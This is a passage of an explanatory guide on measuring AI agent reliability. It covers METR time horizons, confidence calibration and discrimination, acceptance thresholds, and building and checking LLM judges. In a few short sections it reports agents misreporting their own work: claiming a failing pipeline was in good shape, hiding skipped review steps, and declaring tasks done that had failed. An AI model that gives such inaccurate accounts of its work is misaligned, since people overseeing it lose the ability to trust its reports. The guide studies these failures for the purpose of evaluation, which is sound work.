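Setting the success probability to 0.5 gives a 50% horizon of ln(2)/λ, or 0.693/λ. Setting it to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of ln(1/0.8)/λ, or 0.223/λ. The 80% horizon is therefore 0.32 times the 50% horizon, whatever the failure rate. The 99% horizon is 0.01005/λ, or about 1/69 of the 50% horizon.

This model predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes from GPT-5's 50% horizon. METR's figure is 25 minutes, or 0.18 times the 50% horizon, so GPT-5 fails on short tasks more often than the model predicts.

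This is probably because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. METR looked at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, around GPT-5's 50% horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So many of its failures at that length come from particular tasks it can't do, and some short tasks are presumably also beyond it.

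A small change to the model makes it match both of METR's figures. If GPT-5 can't do 11% of tasks, whatever their length, and has a constant failure rate on the others, its 80% horizon is 25 minutes. The table compares this version with the original model and with the logistic curve that passes through both figures.

| Success required | Constant failure rate | Logistic curve | Constant rate, 11% of tasks impossible |
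|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 137 minutes | 137 minutes | 137 minutes |
| 80% | 44 minutes | 25 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 90% | 21 minutes | 9 minutes | Never reached |
| 99% | 2 minutes | 29 seconds | Never reached |

The last two columns agree at 50% and 80% but differ completely at 90% and above, so nobody can work out a 99% horizon from the two published figures. If the logistic curve is right, an airline can make the agent dependable by dividing the work into short enough pieces. If 11% of tasks are impossible for the agent, the airline has to find those tasks and give them to staff.

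METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. It says that measuring them would take many more tasks, including very short ones, which are harder to design and to time. Broken tasks would also matter much more, because if 1% of tasks had a wrong answer key, a perfect agent would score only 99%. The 50% and 80% horizons have very similar trends, and METR expects horizons at higher success levels to grow in a similar way. Even if that is right, a buyer can't work out the current 99% horizon from its growth rate alone.

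The measured ratio also depends on how a task's difficulty for AI relates to the time it takes people. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of that time. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those that take 30 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose at a nearly steady rate.

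Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes falls within the flat stretch, where a slight change in ability could move the horizon by many minutes. GPT-5's ratio of 0.18 may partly reflect this flat stretch in the tasks. Fithian recommends publishing diagnostic plots with each horizon so that readers can see these irregularities.

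### Horizons longer than a working day

Horizons have grown quickly since GPT-5, and the estimates have become less certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, says the interval is wide because the model had solved most of the available tasks, few tasks were very long, and many of the very long ones had only estimated human completion times. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

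If an agent passes nearly every task, the tester has to guess the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50%. Its 80% horizon is shorter, so it is more likely to be within the range of the available tasks. But the usual method fits one curve to all the results, so a shortage of long tasks can affect both estimates.

Errors in human completion times add to the uncertainty in time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis, allowing for these errors. Including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, because counting only successful attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

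The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A constant error in all the human times would cancel out of both the growth rate and the ratio between the 80% and 50% horizons. Errors would not cancel out if the people who timed the long tasks were more skilled than those who timed the short ones, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November 2026. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding.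 In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Those results make a single horizon harder to interpret. A model might have a horizon of many hours for coding but fail a much shorter task that calls for judgment. Adding judgment tasks to the collection could lower the measured horizon even if the model hadn't changed.

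### Minutes or hours at OpenAI and Google

Figures from inside AI companies suggest much shorter horizons than the benchmarks do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimates that the best models had a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success on September 1, 2026. That is 133 times the 80% horizon for OpenAI's internal work and 177 times the one for Google's, which are therefore about 12 and 9 minutes.

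Naam takes the company figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on AI agents in the company's own research, and from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on that model. Google's report also finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of Google's AI research, although AI has automated parts of it. Naam concludes that the benchmark charts badly mislead people about what AI can do now and how fast it is improving. Naam thinks benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a program can grade, while real work is messier.

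Naam estimated the 26.7 hours by converting scores on ECI, an index that combines many benchmarks, into METR horizons; METR did not measure it. The estimate is well above the 16 hours at which METR considers its own measurements unreliable. It also describes the best models available, which were not necessarily the ones in the company data. When Naam compares the same models, the gaps shrink to a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google, which is still far more than the factor of 2.3 that errors in human times might explain.

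Differences in the kind of work may explain much of the remaining gap. METR says its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and that agents do substantially worse when people grade the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across kinds of valuable work, so a gap of 33 or 41 times is consistent with its results. But the gap undermines forecasts that treat METR's horizon as a measure of how well AI does research in general.

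The human times may not be comparable either. METR times people who are new to a project, and they take longer than the project's regular staff would. If OpenAI and Google estimated how long their own researchers would need, the same task would count as shorter at those companies than at METR.

Critics have also objected that some of the companies' internal tasks may be impossible. If people couldn't have done those tasks either, we learn little about the agent from its failures on them. Impossible tasks shorten the 80% horizon far more than the 50% horizon. Under a constant failure rate, if 15% of tasks were impossible, the agent would need to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. The impossible tasks would cut its 80% horizon to 27% of what it would otherwise be, and its 50% horizon to 77%.

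OpenAI's results by task length suggest that something like this is happening, whether the tasks are impossible or just beyond its agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents in the November study completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. With a constant failure rate and an 80% horizon of 12 minutes, they would complete only about 11% of two-hour tasks (0.8¹⁰) and fewer of the longer ones. Their success rate therefore falls much more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate predicts.

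Success seems to depend heavily on the type of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs finished models. A single horizon for all of OpenAI's research averages over these differences. Separate success rates for each kind of work would better show a manager there which jobs to hand to an agent.

Another OpenAI report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), illustrates how much the required success rate matters. It announced that the company had built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That is compatible with an 80% horizon of 12 minutes, because an agent can complete some tasks that take days while failing more than a fifth of those that take half an hour.

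## Testing whether an agent knows when it will fail

An agent that fails one task in five is much easier to use if it can flag the likely failures, because a person can then check only those runs. To test whether an agent can do this, researchers collect a confidence score for each run, usually from 0 to 100, and compare it with whether the run succeeded.

### Ways of collecting confidence

A tester can ask the agent how confident it is of success before it starts. Asking costs little, and the tester can avoid paying for the run if the answer is low, but the agent has seen only the task. If asked after the run, the agent can also consider any errors it encountered. Rabanser and colleagues did this, giving each agent its full conversation history and telling it to consider factors such as whether it had completed all the necessary steps and how clear the task was. If the reply contained no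 usable number, their software estimated one from the errors during the run.

The tester can also infer the agent's confidence by running the task several more times and measuring how similar the runs are. Three extra runs make each task about four times as expensive, and the method fails when the agent repeats the same mistake.

*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) compared these methods using five models and 478 tasks, most of them from τ²-bench. The paper scored each method on how well it told successes from failures, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect. Asking the model afterwards averaged 0.69, comparing the types of action across four runs averaged 0.71, and using the probabilities the model gave its own tokens averaged 0.63. Token probabilities require no extra model calls, but providers often hide them. All three averages are higher than a tester should expect,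 because they use the best variant of each method for each model and set of tasks. The gap between 0.69 and 0.71 is too small to justify three more runs, but a tester who has already repeated every task to measure consistency can compare the runs with little extra work.

The wording of the confidence question affects the model's answer. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that models mostly choose a few round numbers, and that a scale from 0 to 20 gave more informative answers than the usual 0 to 100. When the scale started at 60, the answers still clustered near the top. Rewording the confidence question has a moderate effect. In *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), stated confidence scored 0.91 for stability when the confidence question was reworded and 0.99 when the task question was reworded.

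The conversation in which a tester asks for a rating also affects its accuracy. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models rate their own code. Ratings given in the conversation where the model wrote the code separated working from broken code with a score of 0.89 to 0.92, compared with 0.99 when the same code appeared in a new conversation. The ratings were too high mainly for broken code.

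### Three measures and ten runs

Suppose an agent makes ten runs, of which seven succeed:

| Stated confidence | Runs | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 85% | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 45% | 3 | 1 | 2 |

*Calibration error* measures how far confidence is from the success rate. The tester sorts the runs into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the runs. Princeton's *Methodology* page specifies ten equally wide bins. The gaps here are 20, 15 and about 12 percentage points, so the calibration error is 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.12 ≈ 0.16.

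*Discrimination*, also called AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Seven successes and three failures make 21 success-failure pairs. The success has higher confidence in 12 of them and ties in five, so discrimination is (12 + 2.5) / 21 ≈ 0.69.

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, so lower is better. Here it is 0.17, and the one failure at 95% confidence accounts for more than half of the score. Rabanser and colleagues subtract calibration error and the Brier score from 1 so that higher is better, which gives 0.84 and 0.83 in this example.

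Suppose another agent also succeeds on seven of ten runs but always states 70% confidence. Its calibration error is a perfect 0. But every success ties with every failure, so its discrimination is 0.5, and nobody could use its confidence to decide which runs to check.

Calibration error depends on how the runs are binned. With five bins instead of ten, the runs at 95% and 85% fall into the same bin, where the overconfidence in one group partly cancels the underconfidence in the other, and the first agent's error drops from 0.16 to 0.07. Small samples also inflate the error. If an agent always states 70% and its true success rate is exactly 70%, its error measured on ten runs will still be about 0.11 on average. A report should give the number of bins and runs, and preferably show the results for each bin.

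The Brier score improves as an agent succeeds more often. An agent that always states its true success rate gets 0.79 on the inverted scale if it succeeds 70% of the time and 0.91 if it succeeds 90% of the time, though in both cases it gives no warning of individual failures. The Princeton group uses the Brier score for predictability in its overall reliability score, so accuracy affects that score too. A tester can correct for accuracy by comparing the agent's Brier score with that of an agent that always states the average success rate. In the ten-run example, the agent's Brier score is 0.17, about 20% better than the 0.21 it would get by always stating the average.

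### Accepting work without a check

The practical use of confidence is to set a threshold, accept runs above it unchecked and send the others to a person. *GLiDE* (2026) gives the standard names for the two resulting figures: *coverage* is the share of runs accepted, and *selective risk* is the error rate among them. For the ten runs:

| Rule | Sent to a person | Errors among accepted runs |
|---|---|---|
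| Accept everything | 0% | 30% (3 of 10) |
| Accept at 80% or above | 30% | 14% (1 of 7) |
| Accept at 90% or above | 60% | 25% (1 of 4) |

Raising the threshold from 80% to 90% doubles the number of runs that staff must check. It also increases the error rate among accepted runs, because the run with the highest confidence is a failure and stays accepted while successful runs drop below the threshold. With the agent that always states 70% confidence, staff must either accept every run, 30% of which fail, or check every run.

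The best threshold depends on costs. If a check costs $5 and always catches a failure, and an unnoticed failure costs $100, accepting a run unchecked is cheaper only when its chance of failure is below 5%. *READY or Not* (2026) traces such rules to Chow's work on when a classifier should decline to answer. The calculation requires calibrated confidence. If an agent discriminates well but is badly calibrated, the tester can instead choose the threshold from error rates on past runs and confirm it on new ones.

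*REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026) applied confidence thresholds to an agent's individual decisions. At a threshold of 50%, the agent made 69% of its decisions alone, and 250 of those 251 were valid. At 95%, it made 44% alone. The confidence scores were poorly to moderately calibrated, with an error of 0.13, but they ranked decisions well enough to be useful. The agent succeeded on all 65 tasks it finished without help at the 50% threshold, though this result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 4.5%.

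### The Princeton results

Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. *Key Findings*, the group's summary page, concludes that testers must measure calibration and discrimination separately.

Discrimination on τ-bench improved from a very low starting point. For most of the 15 agents, accepting the most confident airline runs worked no better than accepting runs at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. All the agents were severely overconfident on these tasks, even though the study used only tasks that had passed an audit for wrong answer keys. On GAIA, where discrimination had not improved, leaving out low-confidence runs still raised most agents' success rates a little.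 Only Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident on GAIA.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench gives agents more clues, since the simulated customer reacts to what they do, while the open web creates difficulties that are harder to foresee. They did not test this explanation. The airline results are also imprecise. With 16 successes and 10 failures, random confidence scores would give a discrimination between about 0.27 and 0.73 in 95% of tests. Five runs per task narrow that range only somewhat.

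### Before, during and after the run

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, directly compared estimates made before and after a run, using 100 coding tasks from SWE-bench Pro. A separate agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. Before the run, it could read the code but not change or execute it. After the run, it reviewed the finished fix, either with an ordinary prompt or with instructions to look for bugs first. In the table, overconfidence is the average estimate minus the actual success rate, in percentage points.

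| Model (success rate) | Measure | Before | After | After, looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex (35%) | Overconfidence | 35 | 39 | 26 |
| | Discrimination | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | Overconfidence | 77 | 55 | 40 |
| | Discrimination | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) | Overconfidence | 37 | 34 | 20 |
| | Discrimination | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Every estimate was far too high. Gemini's estimates before the run averaged 99%, which was too high to distinguish harder tasks from easier ones. Predicting the model's actual success rate for every task would have given a better Brier score than any method in the study.

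For all three models, discrimination was slightly better before the run than in the ordinary review afterwards. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking fix reassures the reviewer. In one case the estimate rose from 45% to 82% once the reviewer saw the fix, which then failed. But the intervals overlap heavily (0.49 to 0.78 against 0.42 to 0.67 for Claude), so the study is weak evidence that asking early is better, and stronger evidence that seeing the finished work helped much less than one would expect. The scores are far below the 0.99 that Khullar and colleagues got from reviews in a new conversation, so a new conversation doesn't guarantee a good review.

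Looking for bugs more than doubled the cost of a review, from $0.23 to $0.52 per task. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered confidence by about the same amount on successes and failures, so the reviewer was no better at distinguishing them. A standard statistical adjustment to the ordinary estimates improved calibration far more, cutting the error from 0.42 to 0.01. The adjustment keeps the runs in the same order, so discrimination stays at 0.58, and the adjusted estimates are all close to 35%. For Gemini and Claude, the bug search lowered confidence more on failures than on successes, though the difference could be due to chance.

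In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) instead asked the working agent itself how likely it was to succeed, both after every tool call and after it submitted its answer. They tested ten models on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. All ten were overconfident, and only four were significantly better at telling successes from failures at the end than after the first step. The Claude Sonnet models became more confident as they worked, but in the study by Kaddour and colleagues, a separate agent that watched Claude's progress became less confident on 97% of tasks, whether or not the run later succeeded. One possible reason is that models rate work more favorably when it is in their own conversation, but the two studies also used different models and tasks.

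Barkan and colleagues also measured how overconfidence affects profit. They offered models a series of nine small coding contracts that paid $1 for success and charged $1 for failure, chosen so that each model could do about half of them. The models made sensible decisions given their estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too high. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour after repeated failures and roughly broke even. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline about half the contracts and earned more, although it got little better at predicting which ones it could do.

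Agents do judge some other kinds of task more accurately after the run than before it. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested eight models as embodied agents, which act in a physical or simulated space. All eight improved when asked afterwards, though they still generally overestimated how much they had completed.

Predicting failure during a run is harder. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) followed four models through runs of up to 50 steps and found that stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone. *Last Step Matters* (2026) concludes that early signs of uncertainty cannot predict failure in long research tasks, where agents often abandon one line of search for another.

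*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) points out that a score pooled over many tasks mixes foresight with task difficulty, because an agent can score well just by being less confident on hard tasks. That helps an airline decide which requests to give to staff, but it doesn't show which of five attempts at the same request went wrong. A tester with repeated runs can check whether the agent can identify the failed attempts by calculating discrimination separately for each task where some runs succeeded and others failed.

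### When the agent believes its own account

When an agent is asked after a run how confident it is, it relies largely on its own record of what happened. If that record is wrong, its confidence will be too. In *ResearchGym* (2026), an agent training a model wrote that its "pipeline is in strong state" when its average score was about 17 and the baseline's was 3,395. It had made several such statements after changing code or starting a job, without checking the results.

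Final reports often leave out unfinished work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents had to review a set of files and skipped at least one in 67.9% of runs. When agents delegated the review and left it incomplete, they did not disclose the gap in 83 to 100% of runs, depending on the model. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests and reported "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong place.

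When an agent declares a task finished, it is roughly stating its confidence that it succeeded. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) altered websites to make tasks harder. Four of the six agents that read pages as text declared the task finished in 99 to 100% of runs, and 54 to 85% of those runs had failed. In one failed run, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return and received a forged message saying the return had gone through. It stopped without checking the order's status, which would have revealed the failure. If asked how confident it was, the agent would have relied on the same forged message.

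*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that access to web search made agents more overconfident, while running code, which returns a definite result, made them less so. A tester can have the agent verify the final state with a tool before it states its confidence, and compare its stated confidence with and without that step.

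## Setting up a language model as the judge

The tester should use a program to check any part of a task that a program can check. It costs almost nothing to run, gives the same verdict every time, and anyone can read its code to see why a run failed. The tester should use a judge model for questions a program can't easily answer because people can word things in many ways, such as whether the customer agreed before the agent sent a refund or whether the agent explained a refusal correctly.

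Zheng, Chiang and colleagues popularized the use of language models as judges in 2023 with *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They had GPT-4 pick the better of two chatbot answers, and it agreed with people's preferences more than 80% of the time. Much of the later research on judges also compares pairs of written answers, so not all of its results apply to agents.

### Choosing a format

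A judge can grade one run at a time or compare two. Comparing works well for small differences in quality, such as which of two explanations is clearer, because the judge doesn't need a fixed standard. But it can't give a success rate, because the better of two runs may still be a failure. To measure reliability, a tester should usually have the judge grade runs one at a time.

Pass or fail is a better default for measuring reliability than a scale from 1 to 5. A scale records partial success, which helps a developer see whether a failing agent is improving. However, graders can easily disagree about whether a run deserves a 3 or a 4, and the tester still has to decide which scores count as success. Partial scores can also make an agent's work look better than it is. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on the everyday work of the research group Epoch AI.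 The best models met 65% of the group's standards on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

If the judge is asked only a single overall question, such as "Did the agent handle this well?", it has to decide what matters. Polished writing may then lead it to rate the facts more highly too, a *halo effect*. In *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, Lagonsin (2026) reports that Google advises using a separate evaluator for each criterion.

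Each extra check is also another chance of a false alarm. If a run must pass ten checks, and the judge wrongly fails each one 2% of the time, about 18% of good runs will fail. A general-purpose rubric may not help much either. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges a rubric covering accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. Their agreement with people changed by −1.0 to +2.2 percentage points. A few checks written for the task are likely to be more useful.

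A reference answer helps most when the judge might get the answer wrong itself, because a judge that makes the same mistake as the agent will mark the agent's answer correct. However, the judge may treat the reference as the only acceptable answer and fail a run that reached a valid result another way. In customer service, the company's policy and the facts of the case usually make a better reference than a sample conversation, because they don't favour one wording.

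### What the judge should see

The agent's final message is weak evidence that the task was completed, since agents often report work as done when it isn't. A sensible setup has a program check the database and a judge read the policy, the conversation and every tool call with its result.

*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026), a toolkit for testing judges, can present a trajectory to the judge either as tool calls with their arguments and results, or with the agent's written thoughts included as well. Those thoughts can explain an odd step, but they may also lead the judge to accept a bad step as reasonable. KC doesn't report which version works better, so a tester could try both on the same runs and see which verdicts change.

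Long instructions can be a problem for judges too. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes the judges at MagicSchool, whose AI products millions of teachers use. Five of these judges checked replies against all the instructions in a conversation. Even their best versions flagged between 2.2% and 20.7% of test cases, while the typical judge with a narrower task flagged 0.04%. The company concluded that it should pick the most important instructions and write a separate judge for each. An airline could do the same with its policy.

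### A rubric for a refund request

Suppose a customer asks for a $120 refund. A program first confirms that the database shows $120 returned to the original card and no other change. The judge then answers three questions:

1. Before the agent issued the refund, did it state the amount and the card, and did the customer clearly agree? A question about the refund does not count as agreement.
2. Does everything the agent told the customer about the refund match the policy and the tool results? Fail the run for a wrong amount, date or condition, but not for leaving out a detail the customer didn't need.
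3. Did the agent answer every question the customer asked about the refund, or say that it couldn't?

For each question, the judge quotes the message or tool result it relied on and then answers "pass", "fail" or "cannot tell". The run succeeds if it passes the program's check and gets "pass" on all three questions. A person decides any case marked "cannot tell". The judge is also instructed to ignore length, formatting and politeness.

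The quotations let a person spot a mistaken verdict quickly. People will still disagree about what counts as "a detail the customer didn't need", so the tester should try the rubric on some real runs and add an example wherever two people disagree.

### Order, length and formatting

Some judges favor whichever answer comes first. A tester can detect this *order bias* by showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders. To detect *length bias*, the tester pads an answer with filler and checks whether the judge favors the longer version. To detect *formatting bias*, the tester presents the same content both as plain prose and with headings, bullet points and bold type.

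Soumik's study in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* ran such tests on five models from 2024 and 2025. An unbiased judge would call each pair a tie. Each score below is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the formatted or longer answer, minus the share in which it chose the other.

| Judge | Formatting bias | Length bias |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
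| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

A preference for formatted answers might be reasonable, since formatting could make them easier to read. To check this, Soumik asked two people to compare 30 of the pairs. In this small sample, they chose the formatted version 57% of the time. Every judge except GPT-4o chose it much more often, 73 to 97% of the time.

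The direction of length bias varied by model, although Claude's slight preference for shorter answers may be due to chance, since the test had only 50 pairs. All five judges could recognise when extra length was useful. They preferred a complete answer to a cut-off version of it 88 to 100% of the time.

Order bias was at most 0.04, far below most of the formatting scores. But Soumik measured it with pairs of identical answers, which a judge can easily score as a tie. The same judge could still favour the first of two answers that are different but about equally good. Soumik also cites another benchmark, JudgeSense, in which eight of nine judges tended to pick answer A regardless of content. Testers who compare pairs should therefore still run each pair in both orders.

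A judge that grades one run at a time can't be biased by the order of the answers, but their length and formatting may still affect its verdicts. The tester can have the judge grade some runs twice, once with the agent's formatting and once without it, and count how many verdicts change.

### Nine strategies on five judges

Soumik also compared nine ways of running the judges. The baseline was a plain prompt, and the others included adding a rubric, asking for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict, swapping the order of the answers, and taking a majority vote over several calls.

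The best strategy on ordinary chatbot answers combined the rubric, the reasoning and the swap. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people from 58.0% to 69.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 63.5% to 71.0%. With this strategy, Flash agreed with people slightly more often than Claude did, at about a fifteenth of the cost. None of the strategies tested made a clear difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o.

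Swapping the order of the answers lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.4% to 62.3% on LLMBar, a benchmark where one answer in each pair is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing. This strategy recorded a tie whenever the judge's choice changed with the order, and a tie was always wrong on these pairs. Step-by-step reasoning raised Claude's accuracy on LLMBar from 74.0% to 87.0%. It also lowered Claude's formatting bias from 0.68 to 0.49. It is probably the most useful of these strategies for agent runs, because it also works when the judge grades one run at a time.

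### Preference for a model's own work

*Self-preference* is a judge model's leniency towards its own output or that of a related model. In November 2026, Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that models preferred their own output to better human work on Epoch AI's tasks. When a judge instead prefers its own answer to another model's, its answer may be better, so that preference is weaker evidence of bias.

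A more capable judge isn't necessarily fairer. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu et al., 2026) studied 20 models and found that greater capability does not reduce self-preference and can make it worse, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026). The size of this bias seems to depend on the task. *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) found that judges favoured stories from their own model family only slightly.

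One way to test for self-preference is to have judges from two developers grade the same runs. Suppose agent A uses the same model as judge 1, and agent B uses the same model as judge 2. Judge 1 passes 80% of A's runs and 70% of B's, while judge 2 passes 74% of A's and 72% of B's. A leads by 10 points under judge 1 but by only 2 under judge 2. That pattern suggests self-preference, but the tester needs human labels to find out which judge is more accurate.

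If possible, the judge should come from a developer whose models are not in the comparison. Otherwise, a second judge can at least show how much the results depend on the first. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) used Claude Fable 5.2, one of the models it was testing, to classify wrong answers. It also used a second judge, which found similar or somewhat lower rates of the behaviours being studied.

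### Long trajectories and wrong tool arguments

A judge may favour a longer trajectory even when the extra steps add nothing, which KC calls *trajectory-length bias*. It may also miss a wrong value in a tool call, which KC calls *argument blindness*. For example, an agent might tell a customer it will refund $120 but enter $210 in the refund tool. The conversation looks correct, so a judge that pays little attention to the tool calls will pass the run.

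KC tests for both by altering a correct trajectory. Repeating some of its steps makes it longer but no better, and changing one argument makes it wrong. The judge then compares each altered trajectory with the original, in both orders. Other alterations include adding a call to a tool that doesn't exist and cutting the trajectory off halfway.

If the judge grades runs one at a time, the tester can submit each altered trajectory alone. The judge should fail the version with the wrong argument. It should still pass the padded version if the extra steps did no harm, so the tester should pad with repeated lookups, not repeated payments. A person should check each alteration, because some altered runs, for example those with a step removed, may still be acceptable.

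KC reports no results from these agent tests, so it doesn't show how common either problem is. The measured results cover one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, judging written text. The model preferred a padded answer in 7.5% of 40 English comparisons and 25% of 40 Hindi ones. A tester doesn't need the judge to check every argument, since a program can compare the refund amount with the reservation.

### Repeated calls and panels

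Calling the judge once per run is cheapest. Calling the same judge several times shows how much its verdict varies, and taking a majority vote removes some of that variation. A panel of different models can correct mistakes that only one of them makes. Lagonsin reports that Google recommends calling a judge repeatedly to check its stability and using at least two models to compare verdicts.

Panels of judges are less effective when their members make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models often repeated the errors of Jev, a specialised judging model. The wording of a check may lead every judge to the same wrong answer, or the human label may itself be debatable. On the tests with several human raters per item, the raters had been unanimous on only 10 of 72 sampled errors. But on HealthBench, a medical test, physicians had been unanimous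 on 11 of 12, so disagreement between people can't explain those 11. If the wording causes the errors, rewriting the check will help more than adding judges.

### MagicSchool's flood of false alarms

MagicSchool uses judges to find faulty replies that its staff should investigate. Most of the flags were false alarms. A second model reviewed 140,000 failures from six months of grading and confirmed only 6% of them. On one day, an update to a judge model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11%, although the products hadn't become less accurate. Testers should keep the judge's version fixed, or regrade old runs whenever it changes.

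The company began running the same judge up to five times on each reply, and a reply fails only if every run fails it. The runs stop at the first pass, so most replies still need only about one call. The company also rewrote many of the rubrics and chose each judge's model separately.

Rohlfs and colleagues compared the old and new versions of 21 judges on 2,482 artificial cases. The old judges raised 4,002 flags, of which 24 marked real failures. The new ones raised 88, of which 43 marked real failures. *Precision*, the share of flags that mark real failures, rose from 0.6% to 49%.

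Precision was low at first because real failures were rare. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is faulty, and a judge flags every faulty reply and 1% of the good ones. Among 100,000 replies, it flags 100 faulty ones and 999 good ones, so its precision is 9%. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of good replies instead, precision rises to 50%.

Rohlfs and colleagues credit most of the improvement to the new rubrics, though they didn't test each change separately. The unanimity rule was probably not the main cause. When the company changed only the number of runs, from one to three, flags from three of its judges fell by about 40%. If the judges' mistakes had been independent from run to run, nearly all of the false alarms would have disappeared, so the judges must have been repeating many of them. Five of the 21 new judges use a single run, so the rule has no effect on them.

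The rule is also less suitable for measuring an agent's success rate, because it misses real failures. If a judge has a 90% chance of catching a failure on each independent run, all five runs will catch it only 59% of the time. When 30% of an agent's runs fail, false alarms are a much smaller problem, so a majority vote makes more sense.

To check that the new judges still caught serious problems, the company wrote 570 replies with obvious faults, and the judges flagged all of them. But the company had left out borderline cases and, in most categories, cases on which people and judge models disagreed, so the remaining failures were the ones judges were most likely to catch. Some judges were tested on only 12 of these replies, so a judge with a perfect score could still miss about a quarter of similar failures.

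Precision may be lower than 49% on new cases, because the company used the same 2,482 cases to choose the new settings and to report the results. The two sets of flags also aren't directly comparable, because people reviewed all 88 new flags but fixed rules settled some of the 4,002 old ones. Nobody labelled the replies that the judges passed, so the study can't show how many subtler failures they missed.

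## Checking a judge against human labels

To find out how many failures a judge misses, people have to label runs it passed as well as runs it failed. The tester can then calculate the judge's *sensitivity*, the share of truly successful runs that it passes, and its *specificity*, the share of truly failed runs that it marks as failed.

### Labelling a sample of runs

1. Choose the runs. A random sample from a good agent contains few failures, so add runs that probably failed, such as those that failed a final-state check or that two judges disagreed about. Record how likely each run was to enter the sample.
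2. Give two people the policy, the whole conversation and every tool call with its result. Hide the judge's verdict, the agent's name and the answer key, because any of these could sway them.
3. Have both people label every run independently, after practising on a few runs outside the sample.
4. Have them meet to settle their disagreements and write down a reason for each decision. Keep the original labels, which show how clear the question was.
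5. Compare the judge's verdicts with the final labels.

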